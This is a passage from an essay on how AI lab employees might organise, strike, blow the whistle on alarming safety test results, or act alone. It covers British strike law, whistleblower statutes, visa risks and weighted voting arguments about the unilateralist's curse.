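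A later case, *P v NASUWT* (2003), is more encouraging for employees. Teachers refused to teach a disruptive boy whom their school had been told to take back. The House of Lords accepted that this was a trade dispute, because the teachers disagreed with the school about what it could require them to do.

Suppose a DeepMind engineer's manager tells her to adapt Gemini for choosing military targets. She and her colleagues refuse, and their union ballots for a strike over whether Google can assign them this work. They would have a reasonable case that this is a trade dispute, because it concerns their duties. If they strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon contract, their position is much closer to that of the union in *Hearn*. An engineer who improves Gemini for all its users would have an especially weak case, since her duties may be the same whether or not the Pentagon is a customer.

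DeepMind's organisers have demanded, among other things, an end to military AI and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. The right to refuse fits British strike law better, but the union would have to show that it really cared about its members' duties and wasn't using those duties to campaign against the contract.

Employees who refuse only the military part of their job could also lose all their pay while they do so. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), council staff stopped answering questions from councillors but did the rest of their work as usual. The council had warned them that it would not accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal ruled that it owed them no pay for that period.

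### Protection for individual disclosures

Whistleblower laws often protect people who report illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that such laws didn't help the signers of the 2024 right-to-warn letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. It adds that dismissed employees find it very hard to prove retaliation.

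California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly fills the gap. It protects certain employees of leading AI developers who report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, for example by making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. This second protection might cover the researcher with the hidden test results if management has publicly claimed that its model is safe.

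SB 53 covers an employee's reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have authority over her or the power to investigate, but not to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final law's main protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the evaluation team would probably qualify, but a product engineer who came across the team's results might not.

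The proposed federal law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in the U.S. Senate. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or violations of federal law. It would also cover reports that a company failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the danger was illegal. The person reporting would need only a reasonable belief that they were right.

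An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, sue the company in federal court. If she won, she would get her job back with double back pay, damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights. The bill uses the same burden of proof as the law that protects airline whistleblowers. She would have to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This could matter in cases like the OpenAI dismissals, where outsiders can't tell which explanation is true.

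The bill has wide support but was still not law in early November 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that back it. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

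SB 53 may not last in its present form either. The federal FRONTIER Act would replace state safety laws for the most advanced AI with national rules, according to the office of one of the bill's authors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear what would happen to California's protections for employees.

British law covers reports about a somewhat wider range of dangers. Since 1998 it has protected employees who report something they reasonably believe is likely to put someone's health or safety at risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Public disclosures must meet stricter conditions than reports to an employer or regulator.

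### How the law can discourage consultation

Whistleblower laws give the researcher little protection for showing the test results to her colleagues before she acts, because an ordinary colleague has no authority to investigate. Labour law protects the conversation only if it is about their working conditions.

| What an American employee does | Labour law | SB 53 | Federal bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
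| Asks colleagues to check alarming test results | Only if connected to their working conditions | Usually no | Usually no |
| Reports a catastrophic danger to federal authorities alone | Usually no | Yes, if managing such risks is part of her job | Yes |
| Walks out with colleagues over retaliation | Yes, unless she is a supervisor | No | No |
| Sends confidential files to a reporter | Probably no | No | No |

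An employee who wants the most legal protection may therefore go straight to a regulator without asking anyone. This is less dangerous than a solo leak, but the test in these laws is whether one employee's belief is reasonable, even if nineteen colleagues have seen the same evidence and decided not to report it. The most alarmed person in a group can thus qualify for protection even if she is mistaken.

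Labour law gives an employee who acts with one colleague protection that she might lack if she acted alone. But two people are far too few to correct most errors of judgment.

The law also gives organisers a reason to campaign against job losses from automation rather than demand that labs prevent a catastrophe, because a campaign about jobs is easier to defend. This could bring in more supporters, but some will care only about their jobs, so the number who join will be a weaker measure of how many think the technology is dangerous.

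An employee can use both kinds of protection by reporting the test results to the authorities herself and, separately, joining her colleagues in demanding better rules on retaliation. If she waits for the group to agree before reporting an urgent danger, she may lose time without gaining any legal protection for the report.

### Employees on visas

Visa holders have the same rights under American labour law as their colleagues, but they may not be able to wait for a remedy. The workers in the Baltimore case did not win until more than three years after the company dismissed them, and an H-1B worker who loses a job usually has only 60 days to find a new sponsor.

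Under US immigration rules, an H-1B worker doesn't lose her status merely because she takes part in a strike. She risks losing it if the company dismisses her, lawfully or not. Her immigration status is less clear if the company hires a permanent replacement, since she would still be an employee under labour law but would have no work or salary.

If she had to leave the country, her next employer might have to pay $100,000 to bring her back. The Trump administration introduced that fee for many new H-1B workers coming from abroad. OnLabor reports that a federal judge has blocked the fee, but a higher court could restore it.

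In Britain, a sponsored worker's time on strike is exempt from the usual limit on unpaid absence only if the strike is lawful. A visa holder at DeepMind therefore has even more reason than her British colleagues to make sure that a strike concerns her duties and that the union has held a valid ballot.

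## Whose agreement counts

Labour law determines whether a company can punish employees for acting together, but a worried researcher also needs to know whose agreement would be good evidence that she is right. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among everyone able to take the step she is considering, partly because those people are often easy to identify. They also see arguments for a larger or smaller group, and leave the question open.

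People can deserve a say because they know something useful or because they will bear the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that results such as Condorcet's concern only whether a group decides correctly, not whether everyone had a fair chance to take part. The best-informed group may therefore differ from the fairest one.

### From the safety team to the public

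A lab's safety team knows the most about an alarming test result. But its members share methods and data, and many probably took the job because they already worried about AI, so the team voting alone may overestimate the danger. A security engineer can better judge how outsiders might misuse the result, and a policy adviser may know what the company has already told the regulator.

Asking all staff introduces a different bias. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take a step only because they once judged it a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A vote among those who can take it leaves these opponents out. Lab staff are probably self-selected in a similar way. People who think nobody should build advanced AI seldom apply, and some who come to think so resign, as Jacob Coxon did. A staff vote on halting a training run would therefore miss many of the people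 most likely to vote yes.

Managers may know that the test was faulty, but they also have the most to lose if it was sound. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders argues that a company making a high-risk decision should at least involve people with no conflict of interest. He doesn't fully trust safety staff either, because people who have worked hard to make something safe struggle to think critically about how it might fail. When he worked at OpenAI, an early draft of its Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release models at the highest risk level. He and several colleagues objected, and the company promised not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk. He was still uncomfortable that the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers on whether a model was safe enough.

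The researcher can ask managers for evidence without giving them a vote, and can do the same with staff at rival labs. Those staff could run the test on their own model and would be less likely to share her team's mistakes, but she might have to reveal confidential information to them, and their company could profit from her accusation. Their agreement matters most when any lab could take the step in question, such as adopting a dangerous design.

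The public may have the strongest claim to a say. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a step that any of three people could take and two of them favour, but that would affect millions of others, almost all of whom object. They write that it might be morally better to count the views of the millions. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) treats any threshold below unanimity as a compromise, because it binds some affected people without their authorisation. It also warns that giving more weight to people with more at stake rewards anyone who exaggerates their stake.

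The researcher can't consult the public about secret results without revealing them. Saunders suggests asking for views on hypothetical situations before they arise. A legislature could decide now, for example, which test results a company must never withhold. Where no such rule exists, consulting a regulator who can read the files in confidence is probably the closest substitute for consulting the public.

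### Nine of ten researchers, thirty of a hundred staff

Suppose 100 employees have read the test results, including 10 safety researchers. Nine of the researchers approve of publishing them, but only 30 of the 100 employees do. Among the 90 employees who are not safety researchers, 21 approve and 69 do not.

If people judge independently and differ in accuracy, the best way to combine their votes is to give more weight to those who are right more often. As Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, explain, a person who is right with probability p should have a weight of

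log(p / (1 − p))

A person who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right 90 percent of the time gets 2.2, more than five times as much.

The researchers favour publication by eight votes, and their colleagues oppose it by 48. Publication therefore wins only if each researcher's vote outweighs the votes of six colleagues.

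| How often each colleague is right | How often each researcher must be right for publication to win |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 50% |
| 55% | more than 77% |
| 60% | more than 92% |
| 70% | more than 99% |

A small difference in colleagues' accuracy can reverse the conclusion drawn from a vote. Suppose each researcher is right 80 percent of the time and, before the vote, publication was as likely to be right as wrong. If each colleague is right 55 percent of the time, the odds after the vote are about four to one that publication is right, but if each is right 60 percent of the time, the odds are about 4,300 to one that it is wrong. Nobody at a lab could measure their colleagues' judgment that precisely.

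The split also suggests that at least one of the groups is not judging independently. If publication is right, and each of the ninety colleagues independently had at least an even chance of recognising this, the chance that 21 or fewer would approve is less than one in a million. If publication is wrong, and each of the ten researchers likewise had at least an even chance of being right, the chance that nine or more would approve is about one in a hundred at most. More likely, something has misled many people in the same way. A broken test could have misled the researchers, or worry about the value of their shares could have influenced everyone else. The researcher would learn more by finding out why the groups disagree than by adjusting the weights.

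The groups may also have been answering different questions. The researchers' vote is fairly good evidence that the results are alarming, although a team may gain money and status when others believe in the danger it studies. Whether to put the results online depends more on security, law and what the regulator already knows, which the wider staff may understand better. Both groups could be right if the danger is real but publication is a bad way to deal with it. In that case the votes would support taking the files to the regulator in confidence.

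Rough weights can work almost as well as perfect ones. Abramowitz and colleagues give an example with five experts, three of whom are right 60 percent of the time, one 70 percent and one 90 percent. A simple majority is right 82 percent of the time. The ideal weights let the best expert decide alone, which raises this to 90 percent. Someone who is right only 60 percent of the time can set weights by estimating each expert's accuracy from how often that expert would agree with him, and the weighted vote is still right 89.8 percent of the time. But an organiser who already knows how people voted could choose weights that produce the answer she wants, so she should set them before the vote.

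### What silence means

The 69 colleagues who didn't approve may not all oppose publication. Suppose 25 of them never formed a view. Then 44 oppose publication and 21 support it, a margin of 23, and each researcher's vote has to outweigh only about three colleagues' votes. If the researchers are right 80 percent of the time and the colleagues 60 percent, leaving out the 25 changes the odds from 4,300 to one against publication to nearly six to one in favour, so counting them as opponents would lead to the wrong conclusion.

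Other silent colleagues may agree with the researcher but fear for their jobs. Some may also dread being the one to blame. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on decisions that any one person could force on a group. AI researchers, doctors, judges and elected policymakers considered hypothetical cases, and members of the public played economic games. People usually acted too often, going ahead when a step looked only slightly better than the alternative. But they also avoided sole responsibility for bad results, and this made them less likely to act too often when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

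A colleague's silence could therefore mean that she approved of disclosure but didn't want to be responsible for it. Sharing the decision might make her willing to act. That would help when a warning is justified, but it could also remove one of the few things keeping her from making a mistake.

An organiser who can't ask all hundred could choose twenty at random instead of approaching likely supporters. If thirty of the hundred were supporters, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that at least half of the random twenty would approve.

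The table compares a letter, a poll and a ballot in a hypothetical case where 30 of the hundred support publication, 45 oppose it and 25 have no view. Half the supporters are afraid to sign a letter, and everyone answers the poll honestly.

| | Recruited letter | Anonymous poll of everyone | Secret ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 15 names | 30 for, 45 against, 25 with no view | 30 yes, 45 no, 25 not voting |
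| What it can reveal about silence | Nothing | Whether people disagree, are afraid or don't mind | How many people didn't vote, but not why |
| Effect on the decision | Puts pressure on others | Informs the organisers | Settles it, if people accept the result |

A letter can still be the best way to persuade outsiders, who can check the names and see that the signers took a risk. People risk nothing by answering a poll, so some may approve of things they would never do, but the organizers can ask separately whether the danger is real, whether to publish, and whether the person would sign. A ballot usually combines these into one question, though people may think harder about a vote that will bind them.

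Anonymity can fail in a small team. If the organisers of a poll report that all ten safety researchers approve of publication, management knows how each of them answered. If they report that nine approve, management can assume that any one of them approved and be right nine times out of ten. The organisers could avoid this by publishing only the total for all hundred employees, but then outsiders wouldn't know what the safety researchers thought.

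### When a coalition is the lone actor

The principle of conformity works only if everyone able to act follows it. A coalition's agreement to wait binds only its members, so a single outsider can still publish.

Careless colleagues don't give an employee a reason to become careless herself. If they would have published as soon as they thought it right, their silence suggests that they all judged against it. She can therefore learn more from their silence than from the silence of people who hold back on principle.

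Consulting a few people may be little better than acting alone. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* illustrates this with a campaign for AI rights that any two advocates could start. Almost all advocates think it is too early, but two disagree and start it anyway. Each had a colleague's agreement, but the most optimistic people still decided for everyone.

Larger coalitions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose fifty people form ten coalitions of five, each publishing if most of its members approve. If everyone judges independently, each coalition has about a 3 percent chance of wrongly approving a step worth −1. The chance that at least one of the ten approves it is 27 percent, higher than the 16 percent for one person deciding alone. A single majority vote of all fifty would almost never approve the step.

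The same thing can happen between companies or countries. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone defers to national law, the country with the most favorable view of a project will be the most likely to allow it. In one hypothetical case, nineteen advanced nations decide against spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet, and the twentieth goes ahead. Employees at two labs who agree to refuse a dangerous design can't stop a third lab from building it.

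Consulting others can itself be dangerous. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say that by doing so he unilaterally triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. An employee who has discovered how to misuse a model should be as careful about whom she consults as about publishing the method.

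### The case against conformity

Bostrom and colleagues admit that if they "backtest" their principle against history, it is not at all clear that universal adoption would have helped. Much of what people now see as progress came from dissenters whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do harm, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept the papers secret.

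In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, David Hornbein takes this as strong evidence against the principle. He adds other people who acted against prevailing opinion, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved Americans escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already discourage people from acting alone, and Hornbein thinks another general rule against it would slow progress. He recommends arguing about the specific harm an action might do.

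The principle applies to people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, so some of these cases don't test it. Slaveholders didn't share Tubman's goal. A commenter on Hornbein's post makes a similar point about Ellsberg, whose colleagues had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers exposed. The same limit applies at an AI lab. If nineteen colleagues stay silent to protect their shares, they are not independent judges of the common good. Semmelweis is a better example for Hornbein, since Semmelweis and his fellow doctors presumably all wanted their patients to live. But a hospital could try handwashing and stop if it didn't help.

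*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to work independently when one success is enough. Suppose two people searching for a hidden flaw each have a 30 percent chance of looking in the right place. The chance that at least one finds it is 51 percent if they search separately, but only 30 percent if they have to agree on one place. A safety team should therefore encourage its members to investigate different possibilities. The calculation doesn't apply to publishing secrets, where one mistaken person can do harm that the others can't undo.

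Bostrom and colleagues give several replies to the historical objection. One is that people may remember successful solo actions better than failed ones. This is plausible, but without a count of the failures nobody can say how much it matters. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have passed the test if he had imagined a vote that included outsiders. That may be true, but it lets a determined leaker whose colleagues refuse imagine a public that would have agreed. She needs to choose the group before she knows its answer, and preferably ask some of its members.

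Their best reply is that the curse can be real even if it has done more good than harm. If fear and deference used to suppress too many good ideas, people's tendency to act alone may have partly offset this. They think scientists are now much freer to disagree, so the curse may do more damage than it once did.

Lab employees have less freedom than this suggests. In the earlier example, the chance of a harmful disclosure fell from 97 to 27 percent when fear silenced nine people in ten. If the group also required ten approvals out of twenty, it would block almost every disclosure, including justified ones. The researcher should ask how strongly her workplace already discourages disclosure before she adds another restraint.

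Armstrong's argument that institutions often limit the curse applies beyond drug development. Investors fund many businesses that most people expect to fail, and society gains from the few that succeed. Courts and markets turn biased individual efforts into tolerable results. The curse is therefore a poor reason to discourage people in general from acting alone.

His exceptions are extreme risks, weak regulation and new technology. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous relied on reviews that were designed for ordinary experiments and carried out by people with similar priorities. In the 1920s, governments had little ability to catch the harm from leaded petrol, so its designer should have been more careful. Today a large technology company can release a product to a huge number of people before regulators react.

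Armstrong's exceptions weaken Hornbein's claim that people already understand the danger wherever caution is most needed, but they don't show that employees should stay silent. A lab that releases a poorly understood model is acting within those exceptions as much as an employee who discloses the lab's secrets, so the concern about acting alone applies to both decisions.

### When agreement becomes a veto

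A requirement for agreement can block a justified warning even when nobody sets out to suppress it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) analyses a rule under which any of N people can veto a proposal. Suppose each person would gain b if the proposal passed, but can secure a smaller gain s by vetoing it. She thinks each of the others has a probability q of letting it through, independently of the rest. She will let it through herself only if

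b × q^(N − 1) ≥ s

At a lab, s might be the benefit of staying on good terms with management. If b is ten times s, a person in a group of two will support the warning if she thinks the other is at least 10 percent likely to support it too. In a group of five she needs to be 56 percent sure of each of the others, and in a group of twenty, 89 percent. People who all want the warning might therefore block it because each expects someone else to. They may do better if they can talk first, which the formula leaves out.

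*The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) applies the spoiler case to censorship by a panel of reviewers, any one of whom can stop a publication. Davis also suspects that people sometimes cite the curse to protect an interest group's power. If a researcher accuses a company of hiding test results, the company could easily do this by telling her to wait for a consensus that includes the people she is accusing.

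Such a veto does serious harm when only insiders can see the danger. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that many potentially catastrophic risks could appear long before a model's release. It also acknowledges executives' reasonable fear that staff might treat whistleblowing as permission to give away trade secrets. An independent reviewer with a deadline would address both concerns better than unanimous consent. Managers could give their side but couldn't end the matter by refusing to answer.

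### How much agreement each step needs

How much agreement the researcher should seek depends on the consequences of being wrong. Dietrich notes in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* that the best procedure for independent votes is a weighted supermajority rule. The required majority should be larger when wrongly acting would do more harm than wrongly failing to act.

One version of the hundred-person example gave odds of nearly six to one in favour of acting. If wrongly publishing the files would do ten times as much harm as wrongly keeping them secret, publication would require odds of ten to one, so the group should not publish. If an unnecessary confidential report to a regulator would do only a tenth as much harm as missing a real danger, reporting would be worthwhile even at odds of one to ten, so the researcher should make the report.

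*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* reaches a similar conclusion without the numbers. Solo action can be beneficial when its downsides are small and easy to reverse, or when they fall on the person who acts and everyone else benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement is an example of the second case.

These considerations suggest roughly the following standards:

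| Step | What happens if the employee is wrong | Agreement to seek first |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a colleague to rerun a test | They lose some time | None |
| Reporting to a regulator in confidence | Investigators can reject the report | None, though a check by someone outside her team would help |
| Publishing a letter that contains no secrets | Signers can withdraw, but the company's reputation may suffer | The signers, and a poll if they claim to speak for the staff |
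| Striking | Strikers can return to work | Enough people to have an effect, preferably after a secret ballot |
| Publishing confidential test results | Nobody can take them back | A clear majority of informed staff, and an independent reviewer |

Reporting to a regulator can cause harm, since an agency might leak the files or halt a useful product without checking the evidence properly. If a researcher goes from one agency to another until one takes her side, the most easily alarmed agency will decide what happens. She should consult more people before reporting to an agency that can act drastically with little review.

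If a company is about to release a model that could cause a catastrophe, staying silent until colleagues vote may do more lasting harm than publishing an embarrassing document. A researcher can reduce this risk by agreeing on a deadline with her colleagues at the start and going to the regulator if they haven't answered by then. If the regulator can't act in time either, she may have to decide alone. She should then require much stronger evidence before acting and reveal only what people need to know to avoid the danger.
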